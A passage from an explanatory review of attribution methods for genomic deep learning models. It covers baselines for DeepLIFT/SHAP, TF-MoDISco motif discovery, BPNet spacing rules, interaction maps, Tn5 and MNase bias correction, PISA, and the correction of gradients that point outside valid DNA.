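Every score now depends on a baseline sequence that the user picks. The simplest choice is an all-zeros table, which gradient times input uses implicitly, but it does not represent any DNA. Another option is to use average letter frequencies at each position. Shrikumar and colleagues used 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T in their simulation. The usual choice today is a set of shuffled copies of the input sequence. A dinucleotide shuffle breaks up motifs by reordering the letters, but keeps the number of each neighbouring pair. For example, it preserves how often C is followed by G, a pair at which cells often attach methyl groups to DNA.

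The position weight matrix used earlier shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Because the matrix is a linear model, all three methods give each letter the same score, which is its weight minus the baseline's average weight at that position. The last row is for a region that is 40% G, 40% C, 10% A and 10% T. Averaging over many shuffles of such a region would give roughly the same values.

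| Baseline | G (position 1) | A (position 2) | T (position 3) | A (position 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Equal frequencies | 2.78 | 2.78 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| GC-rich frequencies | 2.22 | 3.33 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Every row has the same sequence, model and prediction, but the scores depend on the baseline. The first G and the first A score equally under two of the baselines, but the A scores 50% higher under the GC-rich one. G is common in that baseline, so a G in the sequence explains less of the difference from the baseline. The ranking of the last two letters also changes. The second row is identical to the centred ISM values in the previous section because averaging over the four letters is equivalent to using a baseline with equal letter frequencies.

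A baseline can also remove an influence from the attribution map. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to its prediction for every G or C, and a 1,000-letter region contains 800 of them, which adds 8. With an all-zeros baseline, the map attributes the full 8 to GC content. With a baseline of equal letter frequencies, it attributes only 3, because the baseline contains the equivalent of 500 Gs and Cs. With shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines, each G or C scores 0.002 and each A or T scores −0.008. These scores add up to zero because a shuffle has exactly as many Gs and Cs as the original. This is useful for finding motifs, but it hides almost all evidence that the model relies on GC content. The DeepLIFT documentation advises choosing a baseline that scrambles the properties of interest and keeps the others.

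Scores also depend on the number of shuffles. When a baseline has the same letter as the sequence at some position, that position's score is exactly zero. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, part of the documentation of a Python library for genomic models, demonstrates this with two copies of the AP-1 motif in a random sequence. With one shuffle, several letters of the second copy score zero. As the number of shuffles rises to 50, the two copies' scores become similar, and each further shuffle changes them less. The library's default, listed in tangermeme's *deep lift shap*, is 20.

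Krumwiede, Hollaus and colleagues (2026) used that setting in *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*. MORC3 is an antiviral protein that also keeps an enhancer of the interferon gene *IFNB1* switched off. The enhancer consists of repeated 192-letter units. The team trained BPNet-type networks on accessibility data from human monocytes with and without MORC3, widening the input from 2,114 to 4,228 letters to fit a whole repeat. They then computed DeepLIFT/SHAP scores against 20 dinucleotide shuffles of each sequence. Scores from the network trained on cells without MORC3 attributed the accessibility of similar repeats elsewhere in the genome to dense clusters of up to 61 motifs.

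The ISM analysis of the interferon enhancer itself used another model, Enformer, with each change made in all seven core repeats at once. This avoids part of the saturation problem, since an intact copy in the next repeat can't compensate. The resulting map highlighted motifs of the SPI family of transcription factors. Replacing all of these motifs in a reporter assay abolished the enhancer's activity, which strongly supports the map. The evidence for the other repeats is weaker, since only one of them, near the gene *TWIST2*, had neighbouring genes that became more active when MORC3 was missing.

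Repeats also cause problems for shuffled baselines. In a repeat such as GGAAGGAAGGAA, the pairs GG, GA, AA and AG are equally common, so a dinucleotide shuffle recreates GGAA at about one position in 16, compared with one in 256 in random DNA. The baseline therefore still contains much of the motif it should remove, which lowers the motif's scores. The repeats in the MORC3 study are longer and more varied than this, so the effect should be weaker there.

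Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* that there is still no consensus on which baseline to use, and according to the tangermeme tutorial, there is no clear way to evaluate baselines. A published attribution map is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names its baseline, and anyone comparing maps for two outputs of a model should use the same shuffled sequences as baselines for both.

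### Scores for letters that are not there

An ordinary importance map scores only the letters in the sequence. A hypothetical importance score estimates what another letter would contribute in the same place. DeepLIFT has a multiplier m(l, b) for each of the four letters b at position l, whether or not the letter is present. If r(l, c) is the baseline's entry for letter c, the hypothetical score is

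H(l, b) = m(l, b) − Σ m(l, c) · r(l, c),

with the sum over the four letters. With several baselines, one averages H over them. For the letter actually present, H equals the ordinary score.

At position 4 of GATA, with equal base frequencies as the baseline, the A that is present and the absent G both score 1.40, while C and T score −1.40. The ordinary map shows that the A is important, and the hypothetical scores also show that a G would do just as well. Motif-discovery programs such as TF-MoDISco use the hypothetical scores to recognise two sites as versions of one motif even when their letters differ.

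These scores take less computation than ISM but are less direct, because the multipliers come from comparing the actual sequence with the baseline, without running the network on the sequence containing the new letter. In a strongly nonlinear model, the real effect of the substitution can be quite different from the score.

### GkmExplain

Some sequence models are support vector machines rather than neural networks. They classify a sequence by its similarity to selected training examples. *Enhanced Regulatory Sequence Prediction Using Gapped k-mer Features* (Ghandi, Lee and colleagues, 2014) introduced gkm-SVM, which measures similarity by the short words that sequences share, allowing gaps, or positions that may hold any letter. Without gaps, longer words occur too rarely to count reliably.

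*GkmExplain* (Shrikumar, Prakash and Kundaje, 2019) introduced an importance map for such models. In tests on models of accessibility in a white blood cell line, scores derived from GkmExplain identified regulatory variants better than ISM and deltaSVM, an older variant score for the same models. The advantage over ISM is surprising because ISM measures exactly how the model's output changes when a letter changes, so GkmExplain cannot describe the model's response to a mutation more accurately. Its scores must therefore reflect the biology more closely than the model's own response does.

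### What the axioms leave open

The axioms describe how scores should relate to a function and a baseline, not to biology, so integrated gradients will produce a complete and symmetric map even for a network that has learned the sequence preference of the enzyme Tn5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms rule out errors from the attribution method, but not errors from the data or the network.

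Completeness is easy to satisfy. Even a method that gave the whole difference in output to the first letter of every sequence would satisfy it. In practice, completeness is mainly useful for catching software errors. The tangermeme library compares the sum of the scores with the difference in predictions and warns the user if the gap is too large, which can happen when the library doesn't recognise one of the network's layers.

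The axioms also don't lead to a single answer. For min(x1, x2) with inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, whereas Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class that treats symmetric inputs equally. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a restricted class. Someone who finds a different set of axioms more natural can still arrive at Shapley values.

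A second kind of test helps to check an attribution map. In *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe*, Klie, Laub and colleagues (2023) applied DeepLIFT to models of plant promoter activity. In many of the most active promoters, the map highlighted only the TATA box, a well-known promoter motif. They then inserted a TATA box at every possible position in 310 promoters, and the predicted activity in tobacco leaves rose by 147% on average. This confirms that the model relies on the motif, which the axioms alone could not establish for a particular map. Because both steps were computational, they test whether the map is faithful to the model, not whether it is biologically valid.

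Even a faithful map of this kind can fail to show how a variant would affect the model's output. Suppose a and b represent two copies of a motif, both present in the sequence and absent from the baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each copy a score of 0.5 in both y = min(1, a + b) and y = a × b. Yet a variant that destroys one copy would have no effect in the first model and would abolish the activity in the second, a difference that ISM detects.

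## From 2018: turning importance maps into motifs and spacing rules

An importance map explains a model's prediction for one sequence, but the model may use the same few dozen patterns in more than 100,000 sequences. To find those patterns, researchers cut the high-scoring stretches out of thousands of maps, group the similar ones and average each group into a motif. They then insert the motifs into artificial sequences, or remove them from real ones, to learn how the number and spacing of motifs affect the predictions.

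### How TF-MoDISco builds motifs

Inspecting a network's filters is unreliable partly because several of them often share the work of recognising one motif, so a single filter may show only a fragment or a near-copy of it. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a program that starts from importance scores instead, because these combine the contributions of the whole network. It works in six steps:

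1. Find seqlets, which are short stretches of high importance. The program adds up the scores in a sliding window and compares the sums with a null distribution, the sums that noise alone would produce. Users can supply one by scoring shuffled sequences. Otherwise, the program fits a sharply peaked curve, the Laplace distribution, on the assumption that small sums are mostly noise. In each sequence it takes the strongest window that passes the cut-off, adds some letters on either side, discards windows that overlap the result by more than half, and repeats.
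2. Separate the seqlets that raise the prediction from those that lower it. For a model with several outputs, the original program also separates them by which outputs they affect.
3. Measure how similar the seqlets are. A quick comparison of short gapped words picks out each seqlet's 500 nearest neighbours, and a slower comparison of the scores themselves follows for those.
4. Cluster the seqlets. The program treats them as a network with strong links between similar ones and looks for densely linked groups, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of groups.
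5. Align and average each group. Starting with the most important seqlet, the program adds the others one by one at the offset where they fit best. It then trims the poorly covered ends, extends the seqlets to fill the motif, and clusters once more.
6. Clean up. The program splits groups that contain two distinct patterns, merges near-duplicates, and dissolves groups with fewer than 30 seqlets.

The slower comparison in step 3 does not use ordinary correlation, because one large score can dominate it. Suppose seven positions score −1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1. One candidate match has the same 4 but zeros everywhere else, and another has a zero in place of the 4 but agrees at the other six positions. The correlation is 0.98 with the first candidate and only 0.87 with the second. TF-MoDISco uses a measure called the continuous Jaccard similarity:

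J(v, w) = Σ min(|v_i|, |w_i|) · sign(v_i) · sign(w_i) / Σ max(|v_i|, |w_i|).

This gives 4/11 = 0.36 for the first candidate and 7/11 = 0.64 for the second. The program applies it to both the hypothetical and actual scores.

By default, the program adjusts its cut-off so that between 3% and 20% of windows pass, whatever the null distribution looks like. It will therefore find seqlets even in maps of pure noise, and later steps have to remove them. The default merging thresholds come from experience rather than theory, so the number of motifs in a published list partly reflects the software's settings. tangermeme includes a newer seqlet finder that calculates a p-value for every possible stretch, which allows seqlets of different lengths.

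A faster rewrite, tfmodisco-lite, is now available. On one accessibility dataset with up to 100,000 seqlets, it ran in a little over 1.5 hours and used 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 5 hours and 35 gigabytes for the original. By default it reads only the central 400 letters of each sequence, so users have to change this setting to find motifs further out.

The rewrite can also match each motif to a database of known ones, using the program TOMTOM. A match usually identifies a family of transcription factors rather than one protein, because related factors tend to have similar motifs. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* used TF-MoDISco and a further round of clustering to derive 508 motifs from models of 189 fetal cell types. Thirty-eight of the motifs resembled nothing in the databases.

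### Contribution weight matrices

TF-MoDISco summarises each group of seqlets in two ways. A position frequency matrix gives the share of seqlets with each letter at each position, like the counts behind a position weight matrix. A contribution weight matrix gives each letter's average importance score. An absent letter scores zero, so

CWM(l, b) = p(l, b) × c(l, b),

where p is the share of seqlets with letter b at position l, and c is the average score of b in those seqlets. Suppose 80% of the seqlets have an A with an average score of 0.50, and the rest have a G with an average score of 0.10. The frequency matrix contains 0.80 and 0.20, but the contribution weight matrix contains 0.40 and 0.02. A letter can look unimportant in the second matrix because it is rare or because the model makes little use of it, and comparing the two matrices shows which is the case.

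The distinction mattered in the best-known application of TF-MoDISco. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, four factors active in mouse embryonic stem cells. They used ChIP-nexus, a version of ChIP-seq that marks binding sites far more precisely because an enzyme trims each DNA fragment back towards the edge of the bound protein.

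The researchers trained the network BPNet on 147,974 regions of 1,000 letters each. For each factor, it predicts a region's read count and profile, as the related model ChromBPNet does for accessibility. On chromosomes kept out of training, BPNet located the peaks within a region about as well as a repeat experiment did. It predicted total counts less well, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.94 between repeat experiments. The researchers suspected that total counts also depend on DNA packaging and more distant sequence.

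TF-MoDISco found 51 motifs in BPNet's DeepLIFT maps. Eighteen had frequency matrices more than 40 letters long, with nearly every position fixed. Most of these came from retrotransposons, virus-like sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. The copies share almost all their letters because they have a common ancestor, whether or not a protein binds them. The contribution weight matrices highlighted only the short stretches within these repeats that predicted binding.

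By contrast, certain A and T letters beside the Nanog motif contributed strongly to predicted binding when present but were not especially common, so only the contribution weight matrix showed them.

The team chose 11 of the other 33 motifs to represent the rest. These included the motifs of Zic3 and Esrrb, two stem-cell factors that the training data did not cover. Further ChIP-nexus experiments confirmed that these proteins bind at their motifs. The team found no sign of a combined Sox2–Nanog motif that earlier work had reported.

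### Finding the motifs again across the genome

The program limits the number of seqlets and discards those that fit no group, so the seqlets used to build a motif are an incomplete list of its sites. Researchers therefore search the importance maps again, using the finished motifs.

Avsec and colleagues accepted a site only if it had a high importance score and matched a motif's contribution weight matrix. This excludes many of the chance matches that a search by sequence alone would return. They found 241,005 sites in the bound regions, and Klf4 motifs were the most common. On held-out chromosomes, these sites coincided with ChIP-nexus footprints more often than sites from two traditional motif programs, MEME and HOMER. The advantage was largest for the short Nanog motif, and it depended on training the network on letter-by-letter profiles rather than on bound-or-unbound labels.

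That comparison favours BPNet somewhat, since the footprints came from the same experiments as its training data. But BPNet also did better on an independent dataset, for which other researchers had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded which regions became less accessible. BPNet's highest-ranked sites for these factors overlapped those regions more often than the top sites from MEME or HOMER did.

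The study of fetal cells used a newer program, Fi-NeMo, and found an average of 839,544 sites per cell type, with two to eight in each accessible region. Cell types with more detected regions also had more sites, so deeper sequencing would probably reveal more. A missing site is weak evidence that a factor has no role at a given place. Researchers can check such a program by testing whether it recovers the seqlets from which the motifs were built. Palindromic motifs, which read the same on both strands, can do badly on this check only because the program that built the motifs and the one that finds sites assign opposite orientations to the same site.

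### Removing and inserting motifs

A list of sites does not show how the model combines them. Nagai and colleagues distinguish two tests for this: removing a motif from a real sequence to see whether it is necessary for the prediction, and inserting it into random sequences to see whether it is sufficient to change the prediction without its usual surroundings.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give opposite results. In the two-copy model y = min(1, a + b), either copy is sufficient, so neither is necessary. In y = a × b, both inputs are necessary, so neither is sufficient alone.

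A single random sequence is a poor background for an insertion, because it may contain a partner motif by chance. Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, recommend averaging over many of them, an approach known as marginalisation or global importance analysis:

importance of a pattern = E[f(x) with the pattern at position i] − E[f(x)],

where E is the average over random sequences x. If a model predicts 2.0 on average for 1,000 random sequences and 3.5 once they contain the motif, the motif's global importance is 1.5. The random sequences should resemble the training data in their general composition. Otherwise the model may respond to the unfamiliar background, and the difference can mislead. Koo and Ploenzke suggest shuffled real sequences, or real sequences from the unbound class, as alternatives.

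Their example is ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly proteins bind RNA. In silico mutagenesis showed that it had learned UGCAUG, the known motif of the protein RBFOX1. Older networks had also learned the known motifs, so this could not explain why ResidualBind predicted better. Inserting different numbers of copies of the motif into synthetic sequences showed that the network adds up the copies' effects. Varying the distance between two copies changed the predictions in a pattern consistent with two proteins interfering with each other when their sites are too close. These experiments establish what causes the model's predictions to change, but Koo and Ploenzke stress that a claim about the cell still needs laboratory work.

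### Nanog and the turns of the helix

Avsec and colleagues used the same approach to look for spacing rules. Just counting the distances between motifs in the genome would have misled them, because 83% of the most common distances (the top 1%) came from retrotransposons, whose copies preserve the spacing.

Instead, they inserted motif A into random sequences and recorded the height h_A of the predicted binding footprint. They then added motif B at a distance d, measured the new height h_AB at the same place, and corrected it for signal spilling over from B. The ratio h_AB / h_A shows how much B helps the protein bind at A. Repeating this for many values of d gives a curve, and swapping the roles of A and B shows whether A also helps binding at B.

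The effect of one motif on another often ran in only one direction. A Sox2 motif raised predicted Nanog binding, most strongly within 35 letters, but a Nanog motif did not raise predicted Sox2 binding. The combined Oct4–Sox2 motif raised predicted binding of Sox2, Nanog and, to a lesser extent, Klf4 over distances of up to about 150 letters, while their motifs had little effect on binding at the Oct4–Sox2 motif. DNA winds around packaging proteins in units called nucleosomes, each of which holds about 150 letters, so this long range would be expected if Oct4 and Sox2 open up the packaging for other factors. Removing motifs from real sequences gave similar but weaker patterns.

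The curves for Nanog also rose and fell at regular intervals. In the importance scores around Nanog motifs, the interval was 10.5 ± 0.3 letters, about one full turn of the DNA helix. Partner motifs at such distances lie on the same side of the molecule. Direct contact between the proteins could explain the pattern, or Nanog might bind the exposed side of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome.

The pattern also appears in the distances between Nanog motifs in the genome and in the measured binding signal, so it is not just an artifact of the network. *MEPP* (2022), which uses a different statistical method and ChIP-seq data, found that Sox2 motifs around Nanog sites have a period of about 10 letters. *InfluenceNet* (2025) recovered the 10.5-letter pattern with a network whose parameters directly describe how one motif influences another. That network was trained on ChIP-nexus data, as the original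 was, so it adds less independent support.

To test the predictions in living cells, Avsec and colleagues used CRISPR to change two letters in either the Sox2 motif or the Nanog motif of one region. They made three independent cell clones for each change and repeated the ChIP-nexus experiments. BPNet had predicted the following results:

| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
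| Sox2 | Footprint lost | Nearly lost close to the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Footprint lost, binding nearby reduced |

This is strong evidence that Sox2 helps Nanog and not the reverse, at least in that region. The evidence for the 10.5-letter rule is less direct, because the edits destroyed motifs without moving them. A more direct test would be to shift one motif by half a turn of the helix and measure whether Nanog binding falls.

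Later work supports the idea that the factors have different roles. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (2026) trained one model on binding and another on accessibility, both on the same 154,827 regions. According to its earlier preprint, *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, the binding model found the motifs of all five factors studied, and the accessibility model found all but Nanog's. This makes sense if Nanog mostly binds DNA that other factors have already opened.

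### Fixed and flexible spacing

In the fetal-cell study, the team ran insertion experiments on a much larger scale, with 138 composite motifs that each contain sites for two factors. They called a pair synergistic if its joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects on a logarithmic scale. For example, if one motif doubles accessibility and the other triples it, independent action would give a sixfold increase, so only a larger increase counts as synergy. Of the 138 composite motifs, 67 were synergistic, compared with only 8.9% of pairs when the team screened all pairs of motifs.

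Of the 67 pairs, 48 strongly preferred one spacing and orientation, often with the centres about 7 or 11 letters apart, which the team calls hard syntax. In soft syntax, the benefit was smaller and faded gradually with distance, disappearing beyond about 100 letters. In one example of hard syntax, a composite motif called Coordinator, the model predicted the strongest effect with the two sites 5 letters apart and pointing the same way. X-ray crystallography had already shown that the proteins sit in this arrangement and need it to touch.

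### Interaction maps

Insertion experiments describe how two motifs interact on average. A biologist studying a particular enhancer may want to know which of its letters interact there. Greenside and colleagues designed Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM) for this purpose. The method computes an importance map, mutates one feature (the source), computes the map again, and records how the score of another feature (the target) has changed:

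FIS(target | source) = C(target, original sequence) − C(target, source mutated).

FIS stands for feature interaction score, and C is an importance score such as DeepLIFT's. To see what FIS measures in the two-copy models, let copy a be the source and copy b the target, with both absent from the baseline.

| Model | Score of b, both copies present | Score of b, a mutated | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = a + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
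| y = min(1, a + b) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| y = a × b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The ordinary map is the same for the last two models, but their interaction scores have opposite signs. A negative score means b compensates when a is lost, and a positive score means b depends on a. Taking absolute values, as Greenside and colleagues do when only the strength matters, would hide this difference.

DFIM takes much less computation than mutating letters in pairs. For a sequence of 1,000 letters, it needs 3,001 backward passes per baseline, one for the original and 3,000 for the mutants, while testing all double changes needs about 4.5 million predictions. DFIM mutates a whole motif by replacing its letters with average background frequencies. This saves time, but the result, like the intermediate points in integrated gradients, is not real DNA.

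Greenside and colleagues first tested DFIM on simulated sequences that counted as positive only if they contained both an ELF1 and a SIX5 motif. The network classified them perfectly, and only ELF1–SIX5 pairs had high interaction scores. They then tested it on real binding data for GATA1 and TAL1, two factors that work together in developing red blood cells. Interactions were strongest when the motifs were less than 20 letters apart, although some strong interactions spanned about 70 letters. A separate study of natural variants had found that changes in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding up to 75 letters away.

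A high interaction score does not prove that two proteins cooperate. Nagai and colleagues warn that several purely additive effects can look like an interaction. In the model y = min(1, a + b), for example, the copies interact only because the output has a ceiling. Any two strong motifs in an already saturated enhancer would produce a similar score, even if their proteins never came into contact.

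### Removing the enzyme's signature

The same tools can reveal that a model has learned a feature of the experiment instead of the cell, such as the sequence preference of Tn5, the enzyme used in ATAC-seq. A network has to learn this preference to predict Tn5 insertions well at single-base resolution.

ChromBPNet deals with this by using two networks. The first trains on closed regions, where there is little real accessibility and the enzyme's preference accounts for most of the pattern. Its weights are then frozen, and a second network trains on the regions of interest with the first one's output added to its own. The method assumes that preference and biology multiply, so their logarithms add:

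ln P(measured) = ln P(enzyme) + ln P(biology).

If Tn5 inserts four times as often at one position as at an equally accessible neighbour, the first network accounts for the difference of ln 4 = 1.39, so the second network does not have to learn it. Researchers then discard the first network and interpret only the second.

Predictive accuracy may not reveal that this correction is missing. In *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution*, Chandra, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 90 types of mouse immune cell with three versions of the correction and with none. All four predicted the accessibility of regions about equally well. The enzyme's preference mainly affects where insertions fall within a region, so total accessibility is less sensitive to it. A researcher who judged the uncorrected model by that accuracy alone would have no reason to distrust its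 maps.

### PISA: which letter affects which position

A conventional attribution map of a profile model gives each letter one score for its effect on the whole profile. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert et al., 2026) introduced pairwise influence by sequence attribution (PISA), which gives each letter a separate score for each position in the profile. PISA runs DeepLIFT/SHAP once for every output position j and stores the score of input letter i as P(i→j). The scores form a grid, with the DNA sequence along one side and the predicted profile along the other. As in any DeepLIFT/SHAP map, the scores for each output position add up to the difference between the prediction there and the baseline prediction.

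The wider the area a motif affects, the longer its stripe. In models of the four stem-cell factors, the Oct4–Sox2 motif influenced Oct4 binding across about 150 letters, while Nanog motifs influenced Nanog binding only nearby. Plots of 800 examples of each motif showed the same contrast. In fruit-fly embryos, a single motif for Zelda, a factor that opens packaged DNA, affected accessibility across about 800 letters.

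PISA also finds motifs whose effects cancel out. Suppose a motif lowers the signal by 2 at each of 10 central positions and raises it by 1 at each of 20 positions around them. Its total effect is zero, so a map of the total count would miss it. McAnany and colleagues found such a motif in the fly data, a run of repeated CA letters that creates a dip in accessibility about 50 letters wide with a raised shoulder on each side. Computationally replacing 712 of these repeats with random letters flattened the dip but barely changed the total predicted signal.

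Enzyme preferences affect only nearby cuts, so they appear in the grid as a narrow band along the diagonal, where input and output positions coincide. In an uncorrected ATAC-seq model, this band overshadowed the stripes of the Zelda motifs. In the corrected network of a ChromBPNet-style model, the band was gone and the stripes remained, which is good evidence that the correction works.

The team then used PISA to correct data from MNase-seq, an assay that maps nucleosomes by using the enzyme MNase to digest the DNA between them. MNase prefers to cut at certain sequences rich in A and T. Closed regions can't isolate this preference because the assay measures nucleosomes themselves, so McAnany and colleagues trained a yeast model to predict the left and right ends of the surviving fragments separately. A letter that positions a nucleosome should affect both ends alike, whereas a letter that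 only attracts the enzyme should affect just the end next to it. The team shifted one grid by 179 letters to line it up with the other, then subtracted, which removed the shared part and left the enzyme's preference. Because the scores for each position add up, they could turn this remainder into a simulated bias signal and train a bias network on it.

With the correction, TF-MoDISco recovered motifs already known to affect nucleosomes. The grids showed that motifs for the proteins Reb1 and Abf1 arrange four or five nucleosomes in a regular row around them. Runs of A had weaker effects, but the model located 12,791 of them, which a conventional motif search could not find without many false matches.

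McAnany and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the effect of new mutations. They used it to design three single-letter changes that would expose a binding site covered by a nucleosome in the promoter of the yeast gene *PHO5*. Two of the changes created an Abf1 motif about 20 letters from the site. When they made the edits in living yeast, the nucleosome moved aside as predicted. A second design also worked, but for a third the model wrongly predicted that the nucleosome would stay in place.

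## From 2019: noisy maps and the attempts to repair them

TF-MoDISco averages many seqlets, which hides how noisy a single importance map can be. High scores often fall on scattered bases outside any known motif, and retraining the same network can change where they fall. This matters most to people studying one enhancer or one variant, because they can't average across many seqlets.

In *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (2024), Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on simulated sequences with planted TAL and GATA motifs until its test accuracy was nearly perfect. They computed attribution maps for the same five sequences using integrated gradients, DeepLIFT/SHAP and in silico mutagenesis (ISM). None of the methods clearly showed where the motifs were, and their results sometimes conflicted on whether a true motif raised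 or lowered the prediction.

Some disagreement is normal because the methods measure different things. For example, ISM gives zero to each of two redundant motif copies, while DeepLIFT gives each a half. Opposite signs are harder to explain this way. However, the evidence comes from only five sequences, in a paper that proposes an alternative to importance maps, so we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is.

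### Why accurate models give noisy maps

Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues showed in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (2022) that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its maps. They trained 390 networks to recognise simulated sequences that contained three to five motifs from a chosen set. Of these, 327 classified held-out sequences with an AUROC of at least 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Because the team had planted the motifs, they could divide the average score at motif positions in each network's maps by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This signal-to-noise ratio varied a lot among the 327 networks and did not correlate with their accuracy.

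One reason is that training rewards correct predictions, and a function can predict well while having steep slopes almost everywhere. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of f is always 1, while the slope of g is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. A gradient map of g would mostly show where the input falls on a ripple of the sine term. Large networks can learn such ripples by fitting noise in the training data, often without predicting new sequences any worse, which machine-learning researchers call benign overfitting.

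Random initialisation also affects the maps. Many different functions fit the training data about equally well, and the random starting weights help determine which one the network learns. This effect can be large, as shown by the correlation of only 0.58 between ISM maps from two training runs, mentioned earlier. ISM doesn't use slopes, so the two networks must have made different predictions for real mutated sequences.

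Some of the apparent noise may accurately reflect how the model makes its predictions. Tseng and colleagues trained a standard network to recognise sequences containing a motif of the transcription factor SPI1, with 88% accuracy. They then built sequences that lacked the motif but contained short strings that strongly activated the network's filters, and accuracy on these fell to 55%. A faithful map of this network should highlight such strings even if they look meaningless to a biologist, so correcting the map cannot fix the problem.

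### Gradients that point outside DNA

Gradient maps have a further source of noise, which comes from the way one-hot encoding represents DNA. At every position of a real sequence, the four entries of the one-hot table add up to 1:

x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T = 1.

The points whose four entries are non-negative and add up to 1 form a shape called a simplex. Its four corners represent the four DNA letters, and the points between them are mixtures. Every position in the training and test sequences is at a corner, so no data constrain what a network does when the entries add up to more or less than 1.

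Suppose a network computes f(x), and a second network computes

h(x) = f(x) + 2 · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

for the entries at one position. The bracket is zero for all real DNA, so the two networks make the same prediction for every possible sequence. But all four gradients at that position are higher by 2 in the second network. Its gradient-times-input map could show a tall letter where the first network's map shows almost nothing.

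Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the part of the gradient that points out of the simplex. The vector n = (½, ½, ½, ½) has length 1 and is perpendicular to the simplex. The length of the gradient G along n is

G · n = (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T) / 2.

Multiplying this by n gives a vector whose four entries all equal the sum divided by 4, which is the average gradient μ. Subtracting it leaves only the part that lies within the simplex:

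G_corrected(b) = G(b) − μ, for each letter b.

Here is the correction applied to one position:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average of the four | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Corrected gradient | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the sequence has an A here, the correction lowers its score from 2.1 to 0.1. The lower score is more sensible because changing the A to a C would lower the prediction by only about 0.2. The correction doesn't change that estimate, since subtracting the same number from all four gradients leaves the differences between them unchanged.

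The angle α between the gradient and the simplex measures how much of the gradient is spurious. Its sine is the length of the gradient's component along n divided by the gradient's total length. In the example this is 4.0 / 4.0025, so α is about 88 degrees and the gradient points almost straight out of the space of valid DNA.

Majdandzic and colleagues measured these angles in networks trained on simulated sequences. In a typical map, 5–15% of positions had an angle above 60 degrees, 10–20% above 45 degrees and 20–40% above 30 degrees. Networks trained on ChIP-seq data for ten transcription factors had similar percentages. At 60 degrees, three quarters of the gradient's squared length lies outside the simplex.

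They then compared maps with the planted motifs for four network designs, each trained 50 times. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs by all three measures. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and two methods that average gradients over noisy inputs or several baselines. Integrated gradients is especially prone to this noise when the baseline is all zeros, as it was here, because the entries at each position add up to less than 1 everywhere on the line from the baseline to the sequence, except at the sequence itself.

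The evidence from real data is weaker. The true map is unknown there, so the team used the average map of 50 slightly different networks as a stand-in, and found that the correction helped most where the angles were large. The paper's before-and-after pictures don't show the typical benefit, because the team picked sequences with large angles and clear motifs after correction. The team warns that the change in an individual map can be subtle. It is largest where all four gradients have the same sign.

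Networks that started from larger random weights had larger angles, as we would expect if part of the initial random function survives outside the simplex, where there are no training data to change it. ISM needs no correction, because it only runs the network on real sequences. For gradient methods, the correction takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse, so there is little reason to leave it out. The correction does not remove ripples or reduce differences between training runs.

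### Gauge freedom

The extra term in h is an example of what physicists call gauge freedom, in which different sets of numbers describe exactly the same thing. For example, the heights of mountains on a spherical Earth can be measured from sea level or from the Earth's centre, and the difference in height between any two mountains is the same either way.

The weights of a sequence model have the same freedom. If we add 1 to all four weights at position 1 of the position weight matrix from the first section and subtract 1 from all four at position 2, every sequence's total stays the same, because each sequence has exactly one letter at each position. GATA still scores 2.70 + 0.70 + 1.00 + 0.81 = 5.21, but the G now looks almost four times as important as the A beside it, although the two were equal before.

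Fixing the gauge means agreeing on a convention that makes such numbers comparable. After the gradient correction, the four values at each position average zero, as do the centred ISM values described earlier. Raw ISM scores instead give the letter in the sequence a value of zero. Both conventions are legitimate, but maps that use different ones aren't comparable.

The choice matters more for interactions. In a model with a weight for each letter and another for each pair of letters, one can raise the weight of an A at position 1 by 1 and lower by 1 each of the four pair weights that combine this A with a letter at position 2. The predictions stay the same, but the model now seems to contain an interaction that wasn't there before. Nagai and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the gauge to separate additive effects from interactions before interpreting either.

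### Training networks for cleaner maps

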